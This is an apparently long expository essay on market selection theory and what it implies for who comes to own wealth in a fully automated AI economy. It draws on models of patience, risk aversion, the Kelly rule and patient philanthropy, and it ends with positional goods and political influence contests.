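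Suppose two investors trade claims on the toss of a fair coin. The first knows the coin is fair, and the second thinks it lands heads 60 percent of the time. Both have logarithmic utility and the same patience, so each saves the same fraction of wealth and divides it between the claims on heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. The second investor's wealth relative to the first's rises by a fifth after heads and falls by a fifth after tails. One of each leaves the second with 96 cents for every dollar the first has, and fifty of each leave about 13 cents. Blume and Easley note that wealth shares here change by the formula statisticians use to update the probabilities of rival theories. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, finds that when utility is logarithmic and each state depends only on the one before, consumption shares follow the replicator dynamics,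 the equation evolutionary game theorists use to describe the spread of successful types, so in these markets the comparison with natural selection is mathematically exact.

Errors in judgment can also be expressed as an equivalent amount of impatience. Believing that a fair coin lands heads 60 percent of the time reduces an investor's wealth relative to an accurate rival's by as much per toss as adding two percentage points to the discount rate. If the investor believes 55 percent, the effect equals half a point. With one toss a year, that investor would take about 460 years to fall to a tenth of the rival's wealth.

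Investors with wrong beliefs can therefore displace those with correct ones. Someone who thinks the coin's probability is 55 percent and has a discount rate of 1 percent will eventually displace someone who knows that the coin is fair but has a discount rate of 2 percent. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan 2008) reaches the same conclusion in a more realistic model, where some investors misjudge how fast the economy grows. If all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose, but the paper's calibrations show that the process is "excessively slow." If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can come to dominate.

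### Growth favors people who are hard to satisfy

Output in the model above is bounded, but Yan's economy grows. Survival there also depends on a third trait, relative risk aversion ($\gamma$), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if $\gamma$ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and a quarter as much if $\gamma$ is 2.

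Blume and Easley work through a simple version in their survey. If total output grows at a steady rate $g$, and $\rho_i$ is trader $i$'s discount rate, their result amounts to saying that the trader with the lowest value of

$$\rho_i + I_i + \gamma_i\,g$$

takes over. Despite its name, $\gamma$ matters here for reasons unrelated to risk, and the same result would hold in an economy without any uncertainty. People who expect to be much richer later, and who will get little from the extra money by then, would rather spend more now. With a certain return $r$, a person lets her consumption grow at the rate $(r-\rho)/\gamma$.

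The spending rules in the earlier table follow from this formula. An owner with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 1 percent spends 1 percent of her wealth a year at any return. An owner with a $\gamma$ of 2 and no impatience spends half of what she earns. The spender in the running example could therefore be someone who cares about her grandchildren's orchestra as much as her own but thinks a second orchestra matters much less than the first.

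An owner with this trait falls behind much faster when the economy grows faster. Suppose her $\gamma$ is 2, and equally patient owners with a $\gamma$ of 1 hold most of the wealth. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year, her consumption grows one percentage point a year more slowly than theirs, and from an equal start it takes 230 years to fall to a tenth of theirs. If the economy grows by 30 percent a year, her consumption grows 15 points a year more slowly, and the same fall takes about 15 years.

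The economy's growth rate can even change which investor wins. If the owner with a $\gamma$ of 2 is perfectly patient and her rival, whose $\gamma$ is 1, has a discount rate of 1 percent, she wins when the economy grows by less than 1 percent a year. He wins when it grows faster, although he cares less about the future. Selection mostly favors patient people when growth is slow, but when growth is explosive it mostly favors people whose desire for more consumption fades little as they get richer. Human ends such as a comfortable house, care and a good hospital are mostly things that a person can have enough of.

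Accuracy matters as well as growth. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) studies two people who have the same utility function and differ only in their beliefs. The one with better forecasts takes over if either total output or $\gamma$ has an upper limit. If $\gamma$ keeps rising as people get richer, the one with worse forecasts may keep a share of consumption, in some cases an equal one, because a huge difference in the value of an extra dollar then corresponds to only a small difference in consumption. The same conditions apply to people who judge their consumption by what others have.

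### The Kelly rule

How an owner invests matters as well as how much she saves. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a bookmaker pays even money. Betting half of one's wealth on heads at every toss raises the average outcome by 10 percent per toss. But a win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so the wealth of someone who wins 60 tosses out of 100 shrinks by about 3.3 percent per toss. The high average comes from a few very lucky people. Betting a fifth raises the average by only 4 percent per toss, but typical wealth then grows by about 2 percent per toss, faster than at any other stake. Betting a fifth follows the Kelly rule, published by the physicist John Kelly in 1956, under which investors maximize the expected logarithm of wealth.

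A similar result holds in markets, where other investors set the odds. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if one trader's way of saving and investing gives the highest expected growth of wealth share, that trader ends up with all the wealth. The winner saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and divides the savings across outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. A rational but more cautious investor can lose to someone whose choices don't fit any consistent set of preferences.

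The theorem in which attitudes to risk are irrelevant reaches a different conclusion because traders in it choose how much to save. In that economy, which has a ceiling, a cautious trader with accurate beliefs saves enough to make up for her lower returns. She can't do this if everyone saves the same fraction.

Trammell and Patel use the Kelly rule to predict who will inherit a fully automated economy. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, and some people invest roughly as Kelly recommended, the probability that those people own nearly everything approaches 1 over time. When saving and access to investments differ, Trammell and Patel expect the heirs to be those who start out richest, are most patient or save as if they were, follow the Kelly rule most closely, and can best bind themselves and their successors to keep saving and investing this way. They contrast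 this with the common expectation that groups with many children will inherit the economy, which they think could still happen if governments permanently capped the ratio between the highest income and the median.

In Blume and Easley's theorem, starting wealth has no effect on who survives. It does matter if richer owners earn higher returns, as Trammell and Patel expect, or if owners are so alike in everything else that their ranking never changes. It also matters because catching up can be slow. An owner who starts with a thousandth of a rival's wealth, and whose wealth grows one percentage point a year faster, needs almost 700 years to catch up.

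Trammell and Patel advise anyone who cares about their future share and isn't already among the richest to take unusually large risks. They admit that most people who try this will go bankrupt, but see no other way to catch up. Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer and others argued in 1991 that overconfident gamblers could prosper as a group, because a lucky few would grow fast enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley answer that with any fixed number of gamblers, each one's share eventually falls toward zero, so the group's share does too. The 1991 argument works only if there are infinitely many gamblers from the start. Massari has since found that selection can fail in economies with very many traders, because some aggressive investors turn out to be right by luck. Blume and Easley's result would be the better description if a few dozen people owned most of the AI, though luck could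 matter for much longer among millions of small investors.

### Where markets fail to select

Real markets are incomplete, because nobody can buy a claim on every possible event. Blume and Easley constructed a small example in which this lets an investor with wrong beliefs outgrow one with correct beliefs. Two people save by buying the same asset. One knows that it will double his money each period, and the other wrongly believes that it will triple hers. Their preferences lead them to save more when they expect a higher return, so she saves more than he does, and his share of their combined wealth falls from a half to less than 2 percent in ten periods. If he could buy a claim that paid off only when the asset doubled, he would take her money instead.

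Owners of AI could easily be in this position. If owners can't bet against each other on growth, one who wrongly expects the economy to grow by 100 percent a year might reinvest everything and become richer than one with a realistic forecast. Selection would then favor the false belief along with the high saving. Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found a case, in a market with only money and one risky asset, where a patient trader with correct beliefs is driven out. In their economies, some trader is robustly driven out, but the accuracy of traders' beliefs doesn't determine which one.

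The theorems also assume, for convenience, that people add up satisfaction date by date, so a single number, $\gamma$, sets both how much a person dislikes risk and how willing she is to let her consumption change over time. Recursive preferences separate the two. Jaroslav Borovička showed in 2020 that investors with such preferences can coexist forever even if one of them has worse beliefs, and that in other cases either may take over, depending on chance. Coexistence occurs for plausible values, when people dislike risk more than they dislike uneven consumption over time. An investor with very little wealth may then save at a high enough rate to stop her decline, for instance because she expects high returns on her bets. Human-centered owners could possibly survive this way, but they would have to save at a higher rate as their share shrinks, which would be especially hard for an owner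 with a hospital to run.

Investors can also keep influencing prices after their share of wealth has become negligible. Kogan and colleagues showed this in 2006 for people with mistaken beliefs, who pay a great deal for claims on events that almost everyone else considers nearly impossible, and few others trade in those claims. In *Market Selection* (2009), they trace this influence to how much a person's share of consumption fluctuates, not to its size, and find that it disappears if $\gamma$ has a ceiling. The spender could still set the price of concert tickets if nobody else went to concerts, but she could not affect the return on robots.

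All these models also assume that people want wealth only for what it can buy. A trader survives in Blume and Easley's sense if her consumption doesn't shrink to zero, so an owner who reinvested everything and consumed nothing would count as having vanished, however much he owned. Some real owners behave more like him than like the traders in the models. Mark Zuckerberg, as Patel pointed out to Trammell and Imas, could have Meta pay out its profits and consume his share, but he would rather the company build more data centers.

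A small change to the model captures such people. Suppose an owner with logarithmic utility also enjoys being rich, so his satisfaction each year is $\log c + \theta \log W$, where $W$ is his wealth and $\theta$ is how much he cares about it relative to consumption. He then does best by spending a fraction $\rho/(1+\theta)$ of his wealth each year. With a discount rate of 10 percent and $\theta = 9$, he spends 1 percent a year, the same as an owner with a discount rate of 1 percent who doesn't care about wealth for its own sake. An otherwise impatient person who cares enough about being rich can therefore displace someone who plans carefully for her great-grandchildren.

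### When everyone has the same adviser

The theorems of the 2000s were mostly about investors' beliefs, and good AI advice would make them mostly irrelevant. Trammell and Patel expect investing genius to stop mattering, because everyone who spends the same amount on advice will get equally good advice. They add two qualifications. First, earning the same return on ten times the wealth may not take ten times as much advice, in which case the rich could buy better advice with a smaller share of their wealth. Second, a trading firm with decades of private knowledge might for a while earn more from the same AI than an outsider would. They think this advantage would fade, because old knowledge loses its value as the world changes.

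Equal advice gives every owner the same error $I$ in the index, so the error cancels out. Equally accurate advice isn't quite enough, though, because if two owners' advisers are wrong by the same amount but in different directions, the owners will bet against each other. Blume and Easley show that each owner's share will then come arbitrarily close to the whole, again and again, as luck turns. Identical advice leaves the owners nothing to bet about, and it also removes differences in learning speed. Among investors who learn from experience, those with more unknown quantities to estimate lose to those with fewer, but too slowly for the effect to show up in the index.

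Removing errors can make selection on values stronger, since the mistakes of patient owners sometimes protect impatient ones. For example, an owner with a discount rate of 1 percent who believes that the fair coin lands heads 60 percent of the time has an index of about 3 percent if there is one toss a year. An accurate owner with a discount rate of 2 percent therefore gains on him by about one point a year. If both use the same AI, he gains on her by one point a year instead, because she no longer has the advantage in accuracy that had offset her higher spending.

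The remaining traits mostly reflect what owners want, and an obedient AI has no reason to correct them. Owners would still differ in patience, in how much wealth they consider enough, in whether they enjoy wealth for itself, in which investments they refuse or can't get, and in how they react to unknown odds. Scott Condie studied investors who consider a range of probabilities possible and prepare for the worst of them. When the economy as a whole faces risk, they can't survive beside someone who acts on the true odds, even if the truth lies within their range. A human-centered owner who kept a large reserve against an AI catastrophe whose probability nobody could estimate would be at the same disadvantage. She would no longer be if the AI could tell her the true odds and she believed it.

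The other remaining difference is that the traders in these theorems are committed to fixed discount rates, while real owners and their heirs may change theirs. A difference of one percentage point takes a couple of centuries to have much effect, so it matters only if an owner's successors keep to the plan for that long. Under explosive growth, the difference in $\gamma$ would have its effect within one lifetime, so no owner would need to bind their heirs.

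An investor can be patient and insatiable without valuing money for its own sake. Trammell gave Patel the example of a utilitarian, someone who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, who saves in order to create new happy beings later. Each additional being would add as much happiness as the one before, so this person would never have enough and could save as relentlessly as someone who collects factories, though they would still have to decide when to stop saving. The owners most exposed to selection are those who want good things for particular people, soon, and in limited amounts.

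## Models of saving now and spending later

An owner who wants good things soon could protect her share by becoming willing to wait for them. She would accumulate wealth exactly as a growth maximizer does, for decades if necessary, and spend it on human ends once the competition was over. Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), six years before his essay on strategy-stealing, that anyone who cares about the distant future has the same reasons to survive and gather resources now, whatever they want the resources for. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people won't spend her resources on making people happy yet if a rival is filling it with copies of himself. She will gather more resources too, or join with others to stop him.

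Christiano concluded that selection favors patience over impatience but does not favor selfishness over kindness. After a thousand years of efficient selection, the most influential people would be those who today care what happens in a thousand years. He found this hopeful because he thought that people's wishes for the far future are mostly generous, and that altruists would produce most of the value in the world even if they controlled 1 percent of its resources.

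But he also expected people's wishes about their own lives to lose nearly all their influence. The spender's wish for a comfortable household is of this kind, so on his argument only the aims she can postpone would keep their influence. How long she would have to postpone them depends on the return, her patience and how quickly she has enough.

### How much to spend each year

Economists usually study this choice with a model that goes back to Ramsey. A person with wealth $W$ earns a yearly return $r$ and spends $c$, so her wealth changes at the rate $dW/dt = rW - c$. She chooses the spending plan that maximizes

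$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,\frac{c(t)^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta}\,dt,$$

where $\rho$ is her discount rate and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. (This $\theta$ is the $\gamma$ of the survival theorems, not the love of wealth that $\theta$ stood for there.) With a $\theta$ of 0.5, an extra dollar keeps about 71 percent of its value to her when her consumption doubles. At $\theta = 1$, a logarithm replaces the fraction.

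On the best plan, her consumption grows at the rate $(r-\rho)/\theta$. She spends a constant fraction $m$ of her wealth, so her wealth must grow at that rate too, and it grows at $r - m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m = \frac{\rho - (1-\theta)\,r}{\theta}.$$

The table shows the fraction of her wealth she spends each year if her discount rate is 1 percent.

| $\theta$ | 5% return | 30% return | 100% return |
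|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 15.5% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | no best plan | no best plan |
| 0.5 | no best plan | no best plan | no best plan |

With $\theta = 0.5$ and a return of 100 percent, the formula gives minus 98 percent, which can't be a spending rate. If this person plans to spend her fortune all at once, waiting a year makes it grow 2.7-fold and gives her about 1.65 times as much satisfaction from spending it, or 1.63 times after allowing for her impatience. A year later she faces the same choice, so it is always better for her to wait. A best plan exists only when $\rho$ is greater than $(1-\theta)r$, which for her means a return below 2 percent.

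Higher returns therefore push owners in opposite directions. Those with a $\theta$ above 1 spend a larger fraction of their wealth and fall behind faster, while those with a $\theta$ below 1 spend less and may put off spending forever. One person can respond in both ways for different goals. The spender may quickly have enough comfort at home, but if she wants to cure as many patients as possible, the millionth patient matters as much to her as the first, so she has a reason to keep the money for cures invested.

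### The wine that always improves

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Pollock asked when we should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Whatever day we choose, waiting longer would have been better, but never drinking it is the worst choice. Landesman (1995), in *When to terminate a charitable trust?*, found the same difficulty in charity. As long as interest compounds and people still need help, a trust that closes in a given year would have done more good by closing later.

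*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven in exchange for one in Hell. Each time he comes out of Hell, God offers him the same bargain before he can collect his reward. He accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake was to judge each offer without considering which later offers he would accept.

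Avoiding that mistake isn't always enough. In one thought experiment, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve decide on them one at a time. She may eat whatever she takes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. If her present choice has no effect on her later ones, each piece is worth taking, so she takes them all and loses the Garden. Resolving to stop after a million doesn't help, because when she gets there the next piece is still worth taking. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve reasons correctly throughout but lacks the power to bind herself. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) also examine binding, and conclude that if it and the other proposed solutions to such puzzles fail, philosophers can no longer call people irrational merely because a trader could take all their money step by step.

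An owner is in a better position than Eve, because the owner's resolve has to hold only until she has spent her fortune. After that, she has nothing left to decide. She also knows that no real investment improves forever, but waiting three hundred years would be as useless to her as waiting forever.

### Patient philanthropy

Some philanthropists literally follow the advice to wait. In introducing an interview with Trammell, 80,000 Hours (2020) noted that $1,000 earning 5 percent a year grows to $17 million in 200 years. Trammell used such figures to argue for patient philanthropy, which is investing money now to give it away much later.

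*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* uses the same arithmetic to argue against waiting. A donor could give $10 billion to poor people today, and they could put it into an index fund themselves. At 7 percent a year they would hold $8.68 trillion in 2126, the same amount the donor would have had by waiting. If they would rather spend the money now, the donor has to explain why her patience should overrule their wishes. A human-centered owner competing with growth maximizers has one answer that an ordinary donor lacks, because money that recipients spend no longer helps human-centered people keep up with owners who reinvest. If the recipients invested it instead, human-centered people would hold as much wealth as before, spread among more of them.

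Donors also affect each other's spending. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, considers a cause with several funders, some less patient than others, and notes that a patient funder has to allow for how her spending schedule changes theirs. If impatient donors already keep a hospital open, she can leave today's bills to them and save for the years after their money runs out. Human-centered owners could divide the work similarly, with some paying for care now and others keeping a share of the wealth for later. The first group's share would still shrink, so the arrangement works only if the second group eventually pays for care.

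### When a rival is waiting too

Waiting does little to preserve the wealth share of an owner who plans to spend in proportion to her wealth. Suppose the spender and the reinvestor each start with $1 billion and earn 10 percent a year, and the spender reinvests everything for the first thirty years. Each then has about $17.4 billion. If she now starts to spend half of her return, her share of their combined wealth falls from half to a tenth in 47 years, the same time it would have taken if she had started at once. She is 17 times as rich when the decline begins, but waiting has only delayed it by thirty years.

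Waiting helps far more if her needs are limited. The $500 million fund that would pay her $50 million a year takes half of her fortune today, but less than 3 percent of it after thirty years. She could then cover her spending forever, and the rest of her fortune would still be 97 percent as large as the reinvestor's. The fund she needs would fall to 1 percent of her fortune after 41 years at a 10 percent return, 11 years at 30 percent and a little over two years at 100 percent.

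An owner who refuses to lose any share of total wealth can't spend a dollar until her rivals do. Two owners who both want to fund hospitals could therefore wait on each other indefinitely, and an outsider couldn't tell them from two owners who only want to reinvest. They could avoid this by spending the same fraction of their wealth, so that neither gains on the other, but this fails if a third large owner refuses to join.

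### What could end the wait

Investment opportunities might run out. If land and other natural resources came to earn nearly all income, as Trammell and Patel expect in the long run, spending would be much safer. A landowner could spend all her rent each year and still own the same land. A reinvestor could enlarge his holdings only by buying from people willing to sell. Otherwise, his savings would just push up the price. Until then, falling returns give an owner a reason to spend but don't keep her from losing ground to reinvestors. At a return of 1 percent, the person with a $\theta$ of 0.5 would spend everything her wealth earns, and a reinvestor's wealth would still grow one percentage point a year faster than hers.

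An owner might also stop saving once she has enough. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets a person choose how many years to live. If each extra year adds less than the last and the total benefit has a ceiling, a very large number gets her close to the best possible result, and she needn't worry that a larger one was available. If the benefit has no ceiling, they can only rank the choices and can't name one that is good enough. The reinvestor keeps saving after the owner stops, so she has to be content with an amount of wealth rather than a share of the total.

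The owners could also agree to stop accumulating wealth at the same time. Carlsmith's power maximizers would refuse, so the agreement would probably need the force of law. Trammell and Patel suggest extending the minimum spending rule for foundations to individuals. The minimum could apply each year, or over a lifetime through a cap on inheritances. They concede that this amounts to a clumsy 100 percent tax on saving above a certain level, and that some people would "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. A human-centered owner could start spending at once under such a rule.

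### Losing the money or the purpose

During a long wait, the money may be lost, or whoever controls it may come to want something else. If these events together occur at a constant rate $\delta$ per year, the chance that the money still serves its original purpose after $t$ years is $e^{-\delta t}$. At an illustrative rate of 2 percent a year, that chance is about 67 percent after twenty years, 37 percent after fifty and 14 percent after a hundred. Nobody has measured this rate for owners of obedient AI.

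In the savings model, a risk of this kind adds to the discount rate. The person with a $\theta$ of 0.5 and a discount rate of 1 percent had no best plan at a 5 percent return. With a 2 percent risk of drift, her effective rate is 3 percent, and her best plan is to spend 1 percent of her wealth a year. At a 30 percent return, the risk would have to exceed 14 percent a year before she had any reason to start spending. Drift therefore stops endless postponement in a slow economy but has almost no effect in an explosive one, where the money that survives with its purpose intact is worth much more.

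The drawback of saving is easier to see for human-centered owners as a group. Suppose a hundred of them, with equal fortunes, reinvest everything, and each year 2 percent of those who still hold their original purpose lose it. After fifty years, about 37 still mean to spend on human ends. If all hundred had instead kept their purpose and spent 2 percent of their wealth every year, they would together hold about 37 percent of what they would have had by reinvesting. The same amount of wealth would be available for human purposes in both cases, but in the second the owners would also have funded hospitals and orchestras for fifty years. The comparison favors the spenders by assuming that their purposes never drift, though drift would not undo what they had already spent.

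The risk of losing wealth affects selection only if some owners face more of it than others. A war that destroys half of everyone's factories leaves each owner's share of wealth unchanged, but a tax on idle fortunes, or a lawsuit by heirs who object to waiting, would hurt patient owners in particular.

Values are also likely to drift toward growth for its own sake. Christiano observed that organizations that value expansion for its own sake expand easily, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising what they stand for. An owner who runs her affairs like a growth maximizer for forty years may come to share his values. Christiano also noticed that a foundation has to hire staff to grow, and that their values slowly pull it back toward those of the people it hires from. Obedient AI would remove that source of drift, since AI staff would pursue whatever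 the founder's instructions required, but the values of the owner and her heirs could still change.

One commenter doubted that anyone would build planners with stable values before competition changed what people wanted, or that such planners would be efficient enough to survive beside less careful rivals. Christiano put the chance of handling the transition between 50 and 90 percent. He also thought a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won early by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

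### An AI that spends on a fixed date

An owner who fears that she will never start spending, or will stop wanting to, could order her AI to spend the fortune on a certain date. Foundations can similarly have a closing date, which a founder usually writes into the trust document or bylaws. NCFP's *Alternatives to Perpetuity* (2005), a guide for family foundations, calls this a "sunset". Trammell and Patel expect owners to bind themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and they note that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. AIs could also enforce a commitment to stop saving.

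Suppose first that the owner can change the date. When it arrives, waiting another year at 10 percent growth would still let her build a hospital 10 percent larger, and an honest AI will tell her so if she asks. The reinvestor is still growing, so spending will also reduce her share. The argument for delay is as strong as it was when she set the date. If she postpones nine times out of ten, the money waits an extra nine years on average, and if she postpones 49 times out of 50, it waits an extra 49. Dai worried that people would care too little about the long term, but this owner could care about it so much that she never opens the hospital.

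If instead she can't change it, the AI will spend the money even if the date falls in the middle of a war, a cheap cure has made the hospital pointless, or the AI has misunderstood what she meant by a hospital. She has given up the oversight that made obedient AI safe to use. Letting her halt the AI in an emergency but not postpone the spending doesn't work, because halting the AI postpones the spending, and she could halt it every year.

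She could give the power to halt to someone who gains nothing from delay, such as a court or a panel of outsiders. That restores some oversight, but the oversight is no longer hers, and the panel's members can take bribes or their goals can drift. She could also spread the spending over many dates, so that a mistake in any year costs only that year's payment. In effect, she would then be spending a fraction of her wealth every year, so it would grow more slowly than the wealth of owners who spend nothing.

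A law can set a deadline for spending without specifying what the money must buy. In *Payout by Charities Over 50 Years*, the law professor Calvin Johnson proposed that American charities be required to spend each gift, with interest, within fifty years of receiving it, partly because the world will have changed by then. Under such a rule, the owner could correct her AI's decisions about what to buy until the deadline, and neither she nor a rival charity could gain by waiting longer to spend. The rule would not bind a reinvestor who gives nothing to charity, and he would know her deadline from the statute and could wait until she stopped competing.

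## What a small share of a large economy can buy

An owner who stops competing for share of the economy may not give up much. Suppose the economy grows a millionfold while her share falls from 50 percent to 0.01 percent. Her wealth rises from half the size of the original economy to 100 times its size, so she is 200 times richer. At a return of 10 percent a year, this would take about 145 years if the other owner reinvested all earnings and she spent a little under two thirds of hers. By the end, she would be giving her hospital and her orchestra 200 times as much each year as at the start.

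In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, the blogger Scott Alexander used similar arithmetic to reassure well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared falling into a "permanent underclass." If the economy grew a hundredfold, he calculated, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million. After that much growth, people with no savings would stay as well off as they are today if charity and government together redistributed 1 percent of all wealth. After millionfold growth, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans now redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. Alexander makes an exception for people who lose their jobs early, because they could run out of money before the growth arrives.

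His stock market example assumes that a small investor's money grows as fast as the economy, so it leaves out selection. The redistribution figures don't depend on that assumption, but they assume that somebody is willing to redistribute. Both calculations also measure wealth in money, and some things people want don't become more plentiful as money does.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in 1976 that growth can give everyone more bread and clothing, but not a quiet house by the sea or a job at the top of a hierarchy. He called goods of the second kind positional. Some are scarce because nature supplies a fixed amount, and others because only one person can be first. He compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

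If every owner spends the same fraction of their wealth on a coast with 100 kilometers of beach, each gets a stretch in proportion to their share of total wealth. The spender's stretch shrinks from 50 kilometers to 10 meters, even though she becomes 200 times richer and spends 200 times as much on beach.

A true growth maximizer spends nothing on pleasure, so he would not bid against a human-centered principal for a holiday house. Her rivals for a house on the beach would be other rich people who want to enjoy it. Trammell and Patel expect quadrillionaires to bid up the world's most beautiful beach and to ignore the million or so family houses around Kansas City. They also note that the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so ordinary land is still cheap.

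That changes if land becomes useful for growth. Once solar panels and robot factories compete for space, the reinvestor wants the pasture too, and farmers have to outbid him. Food would then become expensive even with an almost unlimited supply of machines. If land ended up as the only valuable asset, 0.01 percent of it would be about 15,000 square kilometers, which is plenty for one owner but less than two square meters each if all 8 billion people now alive had to live on it.

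Human attention is also limited. People are awake for about sixteen hours a day however rich they are, so the spender can't hire more of a great teacher's time than the teacher has. The spender's own AI can teach her children instead, if she wants an AI teacher.

### People who want other people

Ben Thompson considers this limit a reason for optimism in *AI and the Human Condition*, a 2026 reply to Trammell and Patel in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He argues that if machines can do every job, everyone can have every machine-made thing, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. But people will still want other people. He says listeners like a podcast partly because a fallible person is speaking, and he expects most people to prefer human lovers to robots and plentiful AI art to make human art more valuable. In 1810, 81 percent of American workers were in farming, and two centuries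 later about 1 percent were, because people had found other kinds of work that nobody in 1810 could have described.

Thompson also accuses Trammell and Patel of inconsistency. They worry that people with every material comfort will still resent those who own more. He replies that if people remain envious in a world of plenty, they will also still want human company, and that this desire creates jobs.

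The history of farming is weaker evidence than it looks. People who left farming found work that machines could not yet do, but after full automation, workers could earn a living only from work that customers specifically want a human to do. Such work would still give people without capital something scarce to sell, and its price would rise as wealth grew.

Thompson's argument works only if someone is spending, and a reinvestor who puts every dollar into growth buys no podcasts. Suppose the spender and other human-centered owners spend a tenth of their income on other people's work. When they hold half of all wealth, that work earns 5 percent of world income. When they hold 0.01 percent, it earns 0.001 percent. If world income has grown a millionfold in the meantime, performers' pay has still risen 200-fold, so they live very well unless they want something the reinvestor is also trying to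 buy.

### How much people care about rank

If people cared only about their own comfort, a small share would trouble few of them. Economists test whether they do by asking them to choose between two imaginary worlds. In *Is more always better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998), about half of the respondents preferred to earn half as much if everyone else earned less than they did.

Later surveys mostly find a smaller minority. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany whether they would rather earn 3,000 euros a month while others earned 2,000, or 4,000 while others earned 6,000. Prices were the same in both cases, and respondents could say they had no preference. About 33 percent chose to be ahead, though this cost them only a quarter of their income. They tended to say they often compared themselves with others, which suggests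 that the question measures what it is meant to.

Rank seems to matter more to people who already have enough. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, quoted a survey in which 33 percent would rather earn $50,000 and be ahead of others than earn $100,000 and be behind them. When the choice was between $200,000 and $400,000, 48 percent chose the lower income and higher rank. The economists Dynan and Ravina found that people's happiness depends on how their group's income compares with the local average, and that the link is much stronger for groups above the average. Both results cover incomes that are ordinary today. If the pattern continued, people 200 times richer would care about rank more than we do.

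But they would care more about their rank in some things than in others. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* reports surveys in which people cared more about outdoing others in houses and cars than in vacation or insurance. In Germany, half of the respondents wanted more leisure regardless of what others had, and a quarter wanted more than others had. Children's intelligence was the only item for which more people chose a higher rank than a larger amount. The spender could therefore be content with her hospital and still mind very much if her children ranked last.

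People who choose between imaginary worlds don't have to live with their choice. Friedman, in *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference*, suggests looking at migration instead. Someone who moves from a poor country to a rich one usually gains income and loses rank, and many more people make that move than the reverse. This evidence is imperfect, because migrants may still compare themselves with the neighbors they left behind.

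Envy is also only part of the problem. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1985 that competition for rank leads people to spend too much on things others can see and too little on things like safety. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, he adds that other people's spending can impose large, tangible costs on those who can't easily avoid them. If richer families bid up every house near a good school, even a parent who envies no one must pay more or accept a worse school.

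### Influence as a contest

Political and legal influence are positional in the strictest sense, because one side's gain is the other's loss. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of such contests. If owner $i$ spends $x_i$, her chance of winning is

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^{\,q}}{\sum_j x_j^{\,q}},$$

where the exponent $q$ measures returns to spending. At $q = 1$, her chance equals her fraction of everything spent. Above 1, the biggest spender gets more than a proportional chance, perhaps because a campaign or a team of lawyers has to reach a certain size before it works. Below 1, small spenders do better than their share.

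Multiplying everyone's spending by a million doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. An owner who becomes 200 times richer therefore gains no influence if her share stays the same. The table shows her chance of winning when she owns 0.01 percent of wealth and all owners spend the same fraction of their wealth on the contest.

| Returns to spending | One rival owns the rest | A hundred equal rivals own the rest |
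|---|---|---|
| Diminishing ($q = 1/2$) | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Proportional ($q = 1$) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Increasing ($q = 2$) | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 in a million |

When she owned half of all wealth and faced one rival, her chance was one half at any value of $q$. With a much smaller share, she could improve her odds by spending a larger fraction of it. If her single rival spent 1 percent of his wealth and she spent everything, her chance would be about 1 percent with proportional returns and about 1 in 10,000 with increasing returns. In both cases, she would have nothing left for the hospital.

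People choose how much to spend, though, and they spend more when more is at stake. Let winning be worth $V_1$ dollars to the spender and $V_2$ to the reinvestor, with proportional returns. She chooses $x_1$ to maximize $V_1 x_1/(x_1+x_2) - x_1$, and he does the same for his side. At the best choice for each, one more dollar of spending brings exactly one dollar of expected benefit, so

$$V_1 x_2 = (x_1+x_2)^2 = V_2 x_1.$$

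So $x_1/x_2 = V_1/V_2$, and her chance of winning is $V_1/(V_1+V_2)$. If they are fighting over where a road should go, and winning is worth a million dollars to each, she has an even chance however rich he is. If they are fighting over a rule that would cost every owner 1 percent of their wealth, his stake is 9,999 times hers and her chance falls back to 1 in 10,000.

The spender could thus compete in small disputes but lose nearly every dispute over the rules of the economy. She could lose small disputes too, because a very rich person may be willing to pay a billion dollars to move a road that spoils his view.

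### Whether money buys policy

Real politics is less tidy than the model. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with the fate of 1,779 proposed changes to American policy. After controlling for what affluent people and organized interest groups wanted, they found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no effect on whether a proposal succeeded. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans agreed on about nine proposals in ten, and that when they disagreed, the affluent got their way only slightly more than half the time. The study defined the affluent as people at about the 90th percentile of income, so neither side's figures show what a single owner of a large part of the economy could achieve.

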